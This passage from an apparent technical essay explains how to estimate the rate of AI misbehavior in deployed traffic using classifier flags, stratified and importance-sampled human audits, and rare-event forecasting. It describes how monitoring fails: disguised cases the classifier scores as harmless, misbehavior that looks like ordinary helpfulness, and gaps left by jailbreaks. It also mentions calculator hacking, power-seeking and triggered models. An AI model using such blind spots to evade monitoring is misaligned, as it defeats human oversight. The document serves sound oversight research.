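Suppose reviewers in the running example read all 10,089 flagged conversations and a random 1,000 of the others. They would find 90 true cases among the flagged conversations and almost certainly none among the others. In the conversations they read, the classifier would have caught all 90 true cases, a sensitivity of 100%, although its true sensitivity is 90%. It would also have flagged 9,999 of the 10,999 harmless conversations, a false-positive rate of 91%, although the true rate is 1%.

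Weighting corrects the estimate of the false-positive rate. Each of the 1,000 unflagged conversations represents about 990 in the log, and with those weights the estimated rate is 1%. Weighting can't make up for the lack of data on sensitivity. By the rule of three, finding no cases in 1,000 unflagged conversations is consistent with nearly 3,000 missed cases in the log, so sensitivity could be as low as 3%.

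Test sets can have this bias too, and it is harder to notice there. If a team collects its known bad conversations from past flags or incidents, the set contains only cases that a person or system detected, and a similar classifier will score well on them. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists audits of current internal traffic separately from tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks. The audits are the better check for this bias, provided they include traffic the monitors didn't flag.

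Auditing flags is still worthwhile. Multiplying the flagged rate by precision gives s × p, the rate of true cases the classifier caught, without relying on a false-positive rate measured on other data. In the running example, reading every flagged conversation takes about 500 hours and shows that at least 90 conversations in the million are bad.

### Recalibrating on live traffic

Defenders of the correction accept that old error rates become outdated. They recommend drawing a new random sample from the traffic being measured, having people label it, and recomputing sensitivity and the false-positive rate. This handles every kind of shift described above, because the labeled sample comes from the same traffic.

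The expense lies mostly in finding enough bad conversations to measure sensitivity. At three minutes per conversation, finding a hundred in a random sample takes:

| Prevalence | Random conversations to read | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2,000 | 100 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 500 |
| 0.1% | 100,000 | 5,000 |
| 0.01% | 1,000,000 | 50,000 |

A developer would have to repeat this review whenever the model, the product or the classifier's instructions changed substantially. If 5% of conversations are bad, the review would take one person a few weeks, but if 0.01% are bad, reviewers would have to read a million conversations. They could then estimate the rate by counting the bad ones, without using the classifier.

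Recalibration also leaves little reason to use the correction, since prediction-powered inference can use the same labels and gives more precise estimates in large samples.

The flagged rate also gives developers a partial check without extra work, because the false-positive rate can't exceed it. If a classifier had a false-positive rate of 1% on the test set but flags only 0.4% of a large live log, the test-set rate no longer applies. If the flagged rate rises, someone has to read a sample of the flags to find out whether misbehavior or false alarms increased.

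For rare behaviors, a reasonable compromise is to take only the sensitivity from test examples. The developer audits the flags to count the true cases among them, then divides that count by the sensitivity. In the running example, the 90 confirmed cases imply a total of 100 if sensitivity is 90% and 180 if it is 50%. The test figure may well be wrong for live traffic, but an error of that size changes the estimate by less than a factor of two, whereas a half-point error in a false-positive rate taken from test examples changed it by a factor of 57.

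## Where to spend a limited number of human audits

If reviewers audit a uniform sample of the running example's log, about 99% of the conversations they read will be ones the classifier didn't flag, although 90 of the 100 true cases are among the flagged ones. Reviewers can use their time better by dividing the log into strata, which are groups of conversations with similar classifier scores, and auditing each stratum at its own rate. A yes-or-no classifier produces two strata, the 10,089 flagged conversations and the 989,911 unflagged ones.

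Suppose reviewers audit n₁ of the N₁ flagged conversations and find x₁ bad ones, then audit n₀ of the N₀ unflagged conversations and find x₀. The estimated prevalence is

(N₁ × x₁/n₁ + N₀ × x₀/n₀) / N

This is the same as weighting each bad conversation found in the audit by one divided by its chance of selection. If reviewers read a quarter of the flagged conversations and 1% of the unflagged ones, each bad conversation they find counts as four if it was flagged and 100 if it wasn't. Statisticians call these inverse-probability weights, and the result the Horvitz-Thompson estimate.

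The estimate is unbiased as long as every conversation has a known, nonzero chance of being audited. As with a uniform audit, a bad classifier can make the estimate noisier but can't bias it. Prediction-powered inference would add nothing within these strata, because every conversation in a stratum has the same classifier label.

### How many audits each stratum should get

Neyman (1934), in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method*, worked out the best split for surveys such as one of Polish workers' families. The number of audits in each stratum should be proportional to the stratum's size times its standard deviation. For yes-or-no labels, the standard deviation is S = √(p(1 − p)), where p is the prevalence within the stratum. With n audits in total, stratum h gets

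n_h = n × N_h × S_h / (sum of N × S over all strata)

In the running example, N × S is about 949 for the flagged stratum and 3,146 for the unflagged one, so the flagged conversations get 23% of the audits and the unflagged ones get 77%. This table compares several ways to split 10,000 audits. Its figures leave out a small gain in precision from auditing a large share of the flagged stratum.

| Flagged audits | Unflagged audits | Standard error, cases per million |
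|---|---|---|
| 101 (the flagged share of the log) | 9,899 | 100 |
| 2,317 (Neyman allocation) | 7,683 | 41 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 46 |
| 9,000 | 1,000 | 100 |

A uniform audit also has a standard error of 100 per million, so Neyman allocation cuts the variance about sixfold. With it, estimating the prevalence to within half its value takes about 26,000 audits instead of 153,600. Stratifying without changing the audit rates, as in the first row, has almost no benefit.

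The exact split doesn't matter much, since dividing the audits equally is nearly as good. But giving 90% of the audits to flagged conversations yields no more precision than a uniform audit. Neyman warned that a wrong adjustment can be worse than sampling every stratum at the same rate. He also advised, as a general rule, against leaving out districts where only 5% of people were workers. Together, such districts could contain as many workers as the districts where workers were common, and the workers' families there might live quite differently. Unflagged conversations pose the same problem, because the bad ones may differ in kind from those the classifier catches.

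A stratum whose audits take longer should get fewer of them. According to *Neyman allocation*, a glossary entry from Poland's statistical office (GUS), the number should be inversely proportional to the square root of the cost per unit, which here is the time per audit. If a flagged conversation takes 12 minutes to judge and an unflagged one takes three, the flagged share of the audits falls from 23% to 13%.

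### When the unflagged audit finds nothing

The sixfold gain is an average over many possible audits, and a single audit usually looks quite different. On average, reviewers would find about 21 cases among the 2,317 flagged conversations and 0.08 among the 7,683 unflagged ones. Each flagged case counts as 4.4 cases in the estimate. There is a 93% chance that reviewers find no unflagged cases, and the estimate is then about 91 per million.

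If reviewers audit 7,683 unflagged conversations and find no misbehavior, the rule of three rules out only prevalences above about 0.04% in that stratum. A prevalence of 0.04% there would be four times the true prevalence in the whole log and would mean nearly 390 missed cases. If reviewers find one case, it counts as 129 cases, and the estimate rises from about 91 to about 220 per million.

When reviewers find no cases in the unflagged sample, the standard confidence interval is also too narrow, for the same reason as in a uniform audit that finds no cases. It runs from about 52 to 130 per million, as if it were certain that the classifier had missed nothing. If the log contained 100 missed cases instead of ten, reviewers would still find none 46% of the time. They would then probably report much the same range, although the true total would be 190.

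Lawyers have the same difficulty when they search millions of documents for evidence and have to show that the search was thorough. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) examines a search that retrieved 1,000 relevant documents and missed 3,000, so its true recall was 25%. With random samples of 100 retrieved and 100 unretrieved documents, the average estimate was 31%. By the binomial formula, about 5% of such samples contain no missed documents, which gives an estimated recall of 100%. Webber points out that people who evaluate their own searches have a perverse incentive to keep the sample small, because a smaller sample is less likely to include a missed document.

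Webber recommends a Bayesian interval with a prior like the Jeffreys prior in each segment. In the running example, a typical audit finds 21 flagged cases and no unflagged ones, and this method gives an interval for the total count of roughly 70 to 420 per million. A uniform audit of 10,000 conversations that finds one case gives a Jeffreys interval of 11 to 467 per million. Stratifying therefore raises the lower limit a great deal but hardly changes the upper one.

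Estimates in medical studies can change just as abruptly with one extra case. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, reanalyzed a study of a virus test used to detect cervical cancer. The study had reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%, based on definitive examinations of 122 of its 435 participants. If the virus test had missed one case among those 122, the corrected sensitivity would have fallen to 70%.

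### Why missed cases limit the estimate

For a rare behavior, N × S is close to the square root of the product of the stratum's size and its number of true cases. The unflagged stratum has only ten true cases, but it is so large that they add more uncertainty to the estimate than the 90 flagged ones. With Neyman allocation, the unflagged stratum gets 77% of the audits and contributes 77% of the variance.

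A developer who wants a more precise estimate should reduce the classifier's missed cases before its false alarms. If the classifier raised a tenth as many false alarms, the variance would fall by 29%, and with none at all it would fall by 40%. If the classifier missed one case instead of ten, with the same false-positive rate, the variance would fall by 76%. With raw flagged rates, by contrast, false alarms cause nearly all the error. Reviewers can remove every false alarm in about 500 hours by reading all the flagged conversations. To show with 95% confidence that the classifier missed fewer than 100 cases, they would have to spend another 1,500 hours reading roughly 30,000 unflagged conversations and find no misbehavior.

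Leaving negatives unchecked can change a prevalence estimate considerably. *Beyond overall accuracy*, a paper on AI screening for tuberculosis, cites a survey in Lesotho whose estimated prevalence ranged from 0.83% to 2.72%, depending on how analysts treated people with unverified disease status. Its proposed remedies include testing a random sample of people who screen negative and weighting the results.

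### Using the whole range of scores

Two strata throw away most of the information in a classifier's score, since a conversation just below the threshold is much more likely to be bad than one with a very low score. With the bell-shaped scores from earlier sections, a developer could divide the log into four bands and apply Neyman's rule to them:

| Score band | Conversations | True cases | Audits | Conversations each audit represents |
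|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 1,070 | 70 | 1,040 | 1 |
| Second | 9,019 | 20 | 1,680 | 5 |
| Third | 90,000 | 9 | 3,545 | 25 |
| Lowest | 899,911 | 1 | 3,735 | 241 |

The top two bands together make up the earlier flagged stratum. The standard error falls from 41 to 25 per million, and the variance is about 15 times lower than in a uniform audit. But this plan is worse at ruling out missed cases. Finding no cases in the lowest band is consistent with about 720 missed cases there, compared with about 390 in the whole unflagged stratum under the two-stratum plan.

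Taken to the limit, every conversation has its own sampling rate. This is importance sampling. Suppose conversation i has probability pᵢ of being bad, and reviewers audit it with probability πᵢ. A bad conversation then has a weight of 1/πᵢ, and the variance of the estimated count is roughly the sum of pᵢ/πᵢ over the log. For a fixed number of audits, this sum is smallest when

πᵢ is proportional to √pᵢ

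A conversation's chance of being audited should be proportional to the square root of its probability of being bad, so a conversation that is 100 times as likely to be bad should have ten times the chance of an audit. When the developer also uses a classifier's prediction for each conversation, as in prediction-powered inference, the chance should be proportional to the square root of the prediction's expected squared error (Li, Zrnic and Candès, 2025, *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*). The two rules are almost identical when the behavior is rare and the probabilities are well calibrated.

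With the bell-shaped scores and exact probabilities, 10,000 audits at these rates would give an estimate with a standard error of about 20 per million. Its variance would be about 25 times lower than in a uniform audit. Estimating the prevalence to within half its value would take about 6,100 audits.

### Unstable weights

Those gains depend on the scores being accurate for the lowest-ranked conversations. Under the optimal plan, a conversation with the average score for harmless conversations has about a 1 in 500 chance of an audit, while one that scores two standard deviations lower has about a 1 in 19,000 chance. If reviewers found a bad conversation at that lower score, it would count as about 19,000 cases, and the estimated prevalence would jump from about 0.01% to about 1.9%.

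Suppose ten of the 100 bad conversations are disguised so well that the classifier scores them like ordinary harmless ones. This is how four audit plans would perform with 10,000 audits, in cases per million:

| Audit plan | Standard error, scores as expected | Standard error, ten disguised cases |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 100 | 100 |
| Two strata, Neyman allocation | 41 | 53 |
| Optimal rates for each score | 20 | 160 |
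| Half uniform, half optimal | Under 30 | Under 50 |

The plan that was best in theory becomes worse than ignoring the classifier. The reviewers probably wouldn't notice, because about nine in ten audits would include no disguised cases and would give an estimate near 90.

The last row shows the simple protection of a minimum sampling rate. If half of the audits are uniform, every conversation has at least a 0.5% chance of selection, so no case counts as more than 200 in the estimate. The variance is at most about double that of the optimal plan when the scores are good, and at most about double that of a uniform audit when the scores are bad. This seems a small drawback for a developer who can't rule out misbehavior that the classifier doesn't recognize.

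Li and colleagues choose the mixture from data instead. They label an initial batch, use it to estimate how large the model's errors are for different kinds of items, and then pick a point between uniform and score-based sampling. Because that estimate may be wrong, they minimize the worst-case variance over a range of plausible errors in it. They tested this on a survey about approval of a US presidential candidate's messaging, on census data, and on three text-labeling tasks where GPT-4o stated its confidence in each answer. Sampling directly by stated confidence often gave wide intervals, because the model was sometimes confident and wrong. The mixture was essentially never worse than either method alone.

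For rare misbehavior, the initial batch would usually be too small for this tuning. A random batch of 1,000 conversations from the running example has a 90% chance of containing no true cases, so it can't show whether low-scoring conversations are safe to neglect. Auditors then have to set the minimum rate by judgment.

Statisticians generally consider importance sampling more effective than stratification at reducing variance, according to *Needle in a Haystack* (2020). Real classifiers give more mixed results. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, compared several plans for estimating how often a deployed classifier makes mistakes, including one that uses importance sampling within each stratum. These are three of their results, where 1 means the same precision as a simple random sample and 2 means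 half the variance:

| Dataset | Labels | Importance sampling | Importance sampling within strata |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 50 | 0.92 | 1.65 |
| Credit default | 500 | 1.02 | 1.42 |
| Handwritten digits (the Digits dataset) | 80 | 3.44 | 2.20 |

On the breast cancer data, poorly matched scores made importance sampling slightly worse than random sampling. Stratifying corrected this, but on the digits data it made the estimates less precise. The lowest error rate in any of the six datasets was 0.44%, 44 times the prevalence in the running example, so these experiments don't test what happens when a stratum contains almost no cases.

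### Allocating audits when the variances are unknown

Neyman's rule needs each stratum's standard deviation, which depends on the prevalence the audit is supposed to measure. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro call the rule generally infeasible for monitoring, because estimating those standard deviations would take many labels. They instead sample every stratum in proportion to its size and rely on the scores within each stratum.

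A rough guess is good enough in the running example, so that objection is too strong there. A small pilot audit of flagged conversations shows how many true cases they contain, so the developer only has to guess the classifier's sensitivity. Guessing 50% puts 9% of the audits on flagged conversations, and guessing 99% puts about half there. With either guess, the standard error is at most 47 per million, compared with 41 for the best split.

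A more ambitious approach is to learn the variances while auditing. Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, study how to divide human labels among many tasks when nobody knows in advance how reliable the AI is on each one. They measure a task's difficulty by the variance that remains after prediction-powered inference has made the best use of the AI's predictions. If the difficulties were known, the number of labels for each task would be proportional to

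√(importance × difficulty / cost per label)

This becomes Neyman's rule when the tasks are strata and the importance of each is the square of its share of the log.

Their procedure starts with a few labels for every task, three in the experiments. It then repeatedly gives the next label to the task with the highest value of

importance × (estimated difficulty + allowance) / (cost × labels so far²)

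Without the allowance, this is approximately how much one more label would reduce the total variance per unit of cost. The allowance covers uncertainty about a task's difficulty and shrinks as the task gets more labels. It is included because a simpler rule that uses only the current estimates can neglect a hard task whose first few labels happened to look easy. In the running example, the first three unflagged conversations audited would almost certainly be harmless, so the simpler rule would estimate that stratum's variance as zero and never audit it again.

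In a simulation with 100 tasks and 2,000 labels, the procedure's expected error was 3.4% above that of an ideal allocation based on known task difficulties, compared with 36.4% for an equal split. Across the budgets tested, it matched the equal split's accuracy with up to 22.7% fewer labels. On a real survey with 68 questions and more than 2,000 respondents, where GPT-4.1-mini predicted people's answers, it saved at most 4.5% of labels. The survey questions differed too little for allocation to matter much, since the hardest had about ten times the variance of the easiest. In the running example, the flagged stratum has almost 900 times the variance of the unflagged one.

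Learning works poorly in the unflagged stratum, which matters most here. The theory behind the procedure assumes that every task has some remaining variance. The unflagged stratum does have some, but a sample of several thousand conversations will usually show none, so the procedure would keep auditing that stratum only because of the allowance. With settings like those in the experiments, it would send roughly 90% of 10,000 audits there, which is a reasonable split but depends little on what the reviewers found.

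Choosing audits well doesn't guarantee a valid confidence interval afterward. Ye and colleagues prove that their allocation approaches the ideal one as the budget grows, but they don't claim that ordinary confidence intervals remain valid when earlier labels determine where later audits go. In the credit card experiment by Wu and colleagues, intervals from adaptive methods missed the true fraud rate far too often. For a published safety figure, it seems better to fix audit rates in advance, perhaps after a pilot whose labels are left out of the final estimate.

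### Pinterest's daily measurements

Pinterest has used score-assisted sampling every day for more than a year. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the system in detail. The system measures the share of user views that go to posts violating a given policy, not how often an AI model misbehaves, but the sampling problem is the same.

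Each post's chance of selection depends on its number of views and on a risk score from Pinterest's safety models:

sampling weight = views × (risk score + a small constant)

The constant keeps every post's chance of selection above zero, and posts without a score get a substitute such as the day's median. A language model with written policy instructions then labels the sampled posts, and the risk scores are never used as labels. To estimate prevalence, the system divides each sampled post's views by the post's selection probability, sums the results for the violating posts, and divides that total by the same sum for all sampled posts.

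In three policy areas, adding the risk score raised the share of violating posts in the sample by factors of 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8, compared with sampling by views alone. Pinterest keeps the prevalences confidential. Finding more true cases doesn't increase precision in proportion, because the cases have unequal weights. In the running example, Neyman allocation raises the expected number of cases in the audit about 21-fold but cuts the variance only sixfold.

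Dobi and colleagues show how far this can go wrong in a simulation with 300,000 posts, a violation rate of 0.5% and 10,000 labels. They raised the risk score to different powers, so that a higher power concentrates the sample more heavily on risky posts:

| Power of the risk score | Violating posts in the sample | Width of the 95% interval, relative to power 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (views only) | 0.5% | About 1.9 |
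| 1 | 1.9% | 1 |
| 2 | Not stated | About 0.85 |
| 4 | 20% | 2.9 |

At a power of 4, a fifth of the sampled posts were violations, but a few posts with huge weights dominated each estimate. The effective sample size, the number of equally weighted posts that would be about as informative, fell to about 1% of the actual sample size. Dobi and colleagues recommend the lowest power that finds enough violations. When they made the simulated risk scores less accurate, the intervals widened by up to 63%, but the average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the truth, as the theory predicts.

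At Pinterest, labeling with a language model was about 15 times faster than human review alone and cost less than a tenth as much. Before Pinterest launches a metric, the model's labels must agree closely enough with policy experts' labels on a test set, and its prevalence estimate must be close enough to the one from a majority vote of three human reviewers. After launch, people check a random subsample of the daily posts. When judged against expert labels in two policy areas, the majority vote of three language-model labels scored 1.8 and 0.6 points lower than a single trained reviewer on F1, which combines precision and sensitivity.

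The sampling weights correct for how the system selects posts, but not for wrong labels. If 0.1% of posts are true violations and the labeler wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of the measured violations will be false positives.

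## Behaviors too rare to appear in the sample

Choosing audits well helps reviewers find cases only if the log contains some. If a behavior occurs once in ten million conversations, a log of one million has about a 90% chance of containing no cases. When reviewers find none, a developer can put an upper bound on the behavior's rate or try to estimate the rate without counting cases.

### What a clean audit rules out

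The rule of three is enough to bound the rate of a single behavior named in advance. If a perfect detector finds no cases in 700,000 replies, the 95% upper limit is 0.43 per 100,000. The limit is higher for behaviors nobody has thought of yet, because someone has to notice a new kind of misbehavior, and there may be several kinds.

Before examining GPT-5.4's live traffic, Williams and colleagues preregistered the hypothesis that no new type of misalignment would occur at or above a calculated threshold. The calculation assumes a sample of about 700,000 replies, at most ten new types, and an audit that discovers a type once it has occurred ten times. It allows a 5% chance of missing at least one type above the threshold. That chance is at most the sum of the chances of missing each type, so the calculation allows a 0.5% chance for each of the ten types.

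If a type has a true rate of θ, the sample contains λ = 700,000 × θ occurrences on average. The actual number varies by chance, and the probability that it falls below ten is approximately

e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2! + … + λ⁹/9!)

The probability of getting fewer than ten occurrences of a type falls to 0.5% when the expected number, λ, is about 20. Dividing 20 by 700,000 gives 2.86 per 100,000 as the rate above which the team can be confident of getting ten. Allowing for 100 new types instead of ten would raise this threshold only to about 3.4 per 100,000.

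The audit found no new type of misbehavior in GPT-5.4's traffic, but a type with a rate just below the threshold would still occur nearly 29,000 times in a billion replies.

The result also depends on the assumption that the audit discovers every type that occurs ten times or more. This is how the threshold changes under other assumptions:

| Occurrences needed for discovery | Share of occurrences the audit notices | Threshold per 100,000 replies |
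|---|---|---|
| 1 | All | 0.76 |
| 10 (the study's assumption) | All | 2.9 |
| 10 | Half | 5.7 |
| 100 | All | 18 |
| 10 | One in ten | 29 |
| 10 | One in a hundred | 286 |

The table assumes that the audit has some chance of detecting each occurrence. But the audit may be unable to detect a type of behavior at all, for example because every case looks like ordinary helpfulness, and a larger sample wouldn't help. If there were ten new types, and the audit had a 5% chance of being unable to detect each one, the chance of missing at least one type would be about 40%, however common they were.

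There is little evidence on the audit's real sensitivity. Williams and colleagues found that the audit would have discovered calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 was released, but they call this limited evidence based on one relatively prevalent behavior. One success in one attempt is compatible, at the 95% level, with a sensitivity as low as 5%.

### Rare prompts and rare replies

A simulation of one million conversations is unlikely to include a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million. One possible remedy is to make misbehavior more likely in the sample and then correct the estimate for the distortion. Several research groups have worked on this and related methods, though mostly not on live traffic.

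A behavior's rate is the chance that the model misbehaves on a prompt, averaged over all the prompts users send. A rate of one in ten million could mean that one prompt in ten million always triggers the behavior, or that every prompt has a one in ten million chance of triggering it. Some methods search for rare prompts and others for rare replies.

### Searching for rare inputs

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares methods for estimating how often random inputs trigger a rare output in a simplified setting. The models were small transformers with one, two or four layers that always output their highest-scoring token. The inputs were strings of random tokens from eight distributions, such as Python code or Spanish words, and one particular output token stood in for the behavior. The target tokens had probabilities between one in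 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times, too few for random sampling to give useful estimates.

One family of methods was importance sampling, which the previous section used to choose audits. Here the researchers generate new inputs instead of selecting them from a log. They draw inputs from a distorted distribution that favors the target token, then give each success a weight of

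(probability of the input under the original distribution) / (probability under the distorted one)

Both versions of the method built the distorted distribution using the model's gradients, which show which input tokens raise the target's score. One adjusted each position in the input separately. The other took a random walk through whole inputs, so it could exploit combinations of tokens, and it did better on the larger models.

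The second family, activation extrapolation, can estimate the behavior's rate without finding an input that triggers it. Its best version records the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs and splits each into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, which turns n real activations into n² synthetic ones, and counts how many would produce the target token. The estimate is accurate only if the two parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated.

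Wu and Hilton compared the estimates with the results of about 4.3 billion random samples. Importance sampling did best, followed by activation extrapolation, and both beat random sampling. But the reference values are uncertain for the rarest tokens, because a one-in-a-billion token would appear only about four times.

Importance sampling works only if the search finds inputs that produce the behavior. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody could find an input that produces a chosen hash, so importance sampling would estimate the probability of that output as zero, although it is easy to calculate by treating the hash as random.

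Some estimates in the experiments were also zero. Wu and Hilton's error measure is undefined at zero, so they adjusted each method's outputs with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would have those probabilities in a real deployment. They developed an error measure that is defined at zero and found that the ranking of methods depends on how heavily underestimates are penalized relative to overestimates. Activation extrapolation tends to overestimate rare events, so it can rank above the other methods when underestimates are penalized much more heavily.

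Importance sampling is also hard to apply to live traffic, because the weights require the probability that users would send each prompt, and nobody can calculate that for real conversations. Wu and Hilton avoided this problem by defining the input distribution themselves, and they suggest using a separate generative model to define more realistic ones. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) applies importance sampling to benchmarks that models have almost solved. By concentrating on failure-prone inputs, it estimates error rates of 0.01% to 0.1% with a relative standard error of about 1%. At an error rate of 0.01%, uniform sampling would need about 100 million trials to reach that precision.

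### Sampling from an unsafe version of the model

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) keep each prompt fixed and look for rare replies. They began with 313 harmful requests from a standard benchmark. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose its most likely next token. When it answered each request 10,000 times with normal random sampling, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74.0% of them.

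The weights are easy to calculate for replies, because a language model assigns a probability to every token it writes, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole reply. Angell and colleagues partly remove the pattern of internal activity that makes the model refuse requests. They sample replies from this unsafe version and weight each harmful one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version. If the unsafe version writes a certain harmful reply 1% of the time and the original writes it once in a million replies, each appearance in the sample counts as 0.0001 cases.

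Very unequal weights would make the estimate unstable, so researchers keep the unsafe version of the model close to the original. They can blend the original model's token probabilities into the unsafe version's, or switch to the original model after the first few tokens.

The method's estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples per request, though it used 10 to 20 times fewer samples. With 500 samples, it could estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000. At that probability, 10,000 ordinary samples contain only one harmful reply on average. The comparison excluded requests whose ordinary samples contained none, so it provides little evidence about the method's accuracy at smaller probabilities. For one request, the method estimated a probability of 5 in a trillion that Phi-4 would give a harmful reply, which is too small to confirm by direct sampling.

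The unsafe version has to produce every important kind of harmful reply reasonably often. Suppose the original model gives one kind once in a million replies and a subtler kind nine times in a million. The unsafe version raises the first to 1% but doesn't affect the second. A sample of 500 would contain about five replies of the first kind, each counting as 0.0001 of a case, and almost certainly none of the second. The estimate would be one in a million, a tenth of the true rate, and nothing in the sample would show the error.

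Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) call this problem under-coverage in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. They also point out that Angell and colleagues need examples of harmful replies to build the unsafe version, and these may be hard to get for a very rare behavior. Yang and colleagues' method changes the model's weights, guided by a smooth score that rises as the event becomes more likely. They tested it on more than 300 events with independently estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion. For events rarer than one in ten million on GPT-2, estimates from 128 samples were within a factor of about 16 of the truth 95% of the time, on average. This is much better evidence for very small probabilities, but the models were small and Yang and colleagues chose the events because they were easy to verify.

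Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample from the original model without using a second one. They repeatedly shift sampling effort toward partly written replies that seem to be heading for the rare event, judging by the model's internal activity.

The judge's mistakes may be a bigger obstacle than any of this. Even with perfect sampling, these methods estimate how often the judge flags the behavior, and when the behavior is this rare, almost all of those flags can be false alarms. Wu and Hilton don't have this problem because a program can check exactly whether a token appeared.

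Even a perfect estimate for one prompt doesn't give the rate in live traffic. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance of giving a harmful reply to one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes was 1.3 in ten million, but 28% for one rewording of it. If users chose among the 26 wordings equally often, the average would be at least 1.1%, roughly 80,000 times the original's.

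### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) measures the chance of a bad reply for each of several hundred prompts, then predicts the highest chance in a much larger set of prompts. The prediction uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used for events such as record floods. The theory implies that the highest values from many different distributions follow one of a few standard patterns.

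The first step is to turn each prompt's probability of a bad reply, p, into a score, ψ = −log(−log p). If S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ, the method assumes that for high scores

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it. The score that one prompt in n exceeds is then −(log n + b)/a.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, one in 100 has a probability of at least 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and the straight line implies that it shrinks by another third each time the number of prompts grows tenfold:

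| Number of prompts | Chance of a bad reply to the riskiest prompt |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 0.2% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 6.5% |

Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models with 100,000 generated prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. In most experiments, they measured the probability that the model would produce one specific harmful sentence, because this can be calculated in a single pass. They fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 prompts and predicted the highest probability among up to 90,000 others. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

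They also forecast how many prompts would have a probability above a given threshold, which is closer to a prevalence. These forecasts were off by a factor of about 6 on average, compared with several thousand for the simpler method. In a separate test with multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, the average error was a factor of about 11.

These results assume that the test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution. The forecasts covered up to about 1,000 times as many prompts as the tests. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of prompts, but they haven't tested it at that scale.

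### When unseen failures are different

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives two conditions for an accurate forecast: the fitted line must stay nearly straight far beyond the data, and the test prompts must include the kinds that cause the worst failures in deployment. In the paper's game, a model must keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts are optimized attacks. A test set of 44 prompts has about an 87% chance of containing no attacks, while a deployment of 891 prompts very likely contains at least one. If the test set has none, the line is fitted only to ordinary prompts and can't predict how well the attacks work.

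Schwarzer and Niekum measured the probability that a model's reply to real WildChat prompts marked as toxic would begin with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was again too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example, which they chose to illustrate a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts was about 60 times too low for the worst of 2,050 others. They propose training models to fail in ways that are easier to forecast, which greatly reduced forecast errors in their experiments.

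Supporters of these methods can reply that direct counting is impractical. Ruling out a rate of one in ten million would take 30 million conversations with no cases, and estimating it to within half its value would take about 150 million. People can't read that many, and even a classifier that wrongly flagged only one conversation in a million would produce ten false alarms for every true case. Schwarzer and Niekum also argue for extrapolation over importance sampling because deliberately causing many severe failures may be dangerous even in a test.

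I would separate the two sides by testing forecasts on failures that the forecaster has never seen.

  

Jones and colleagues and Schwarzer and Niekum each randomly split a single collection of prompts. This is a fair test of whether the line stays straight, and it can reveal kinds of failure that are missing from the small set but present in the large one, though not kinds missing from both. Angell and colleagues' test of how well their estimates predict risk on new prompts is weaker still. They randomly divided 7,725 rewordings of the same 309 requests, so most of the "unseen" prompts had close relatives in the test set.

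A harder check would be to remove every example of one kind of failure, such as a family of jailbreaks, before making the forecast, and then test whether the forecast still holds after adding them back. For importance sampling, one team could train a model to misbehave in response to a trigger of known frequency, and a second team, unaware of the trigger, could estimate the rate of misbehavior. Estimates close to the known rate would support the method, but estimates near zero would mean the critics are right that the search finds only familiar failures.

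Developers can also check forecasts after a release, when they have far more data. Suppose a developer uses one million conversations to forecast that a behavior occurs in one in ten million, then runs a classifier on the next 100 million. If the classifier flags one conversation in 100,000, reviewers could read all 1,000 flagged conversations in about 50 hours. With a classifier sensitivity of 90%, they should find about nine true cases if the forecast was right, and hundreds if it was 100 times too low. This check would still miss failures that the classifier doesn't recognize.

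Until such checks exist, a low estimate from importance sampling may only mean that the search failed. A high estimate is good evidence of a problem, because it comes with harmful replies that people can read. All of these methods also need a definition of the behavior in advance, so for misbehavior that nobody has defined, developers still depend on the audit and its threshold of 2.9 per 100,000.

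## When human reviewers disagree or are wrong

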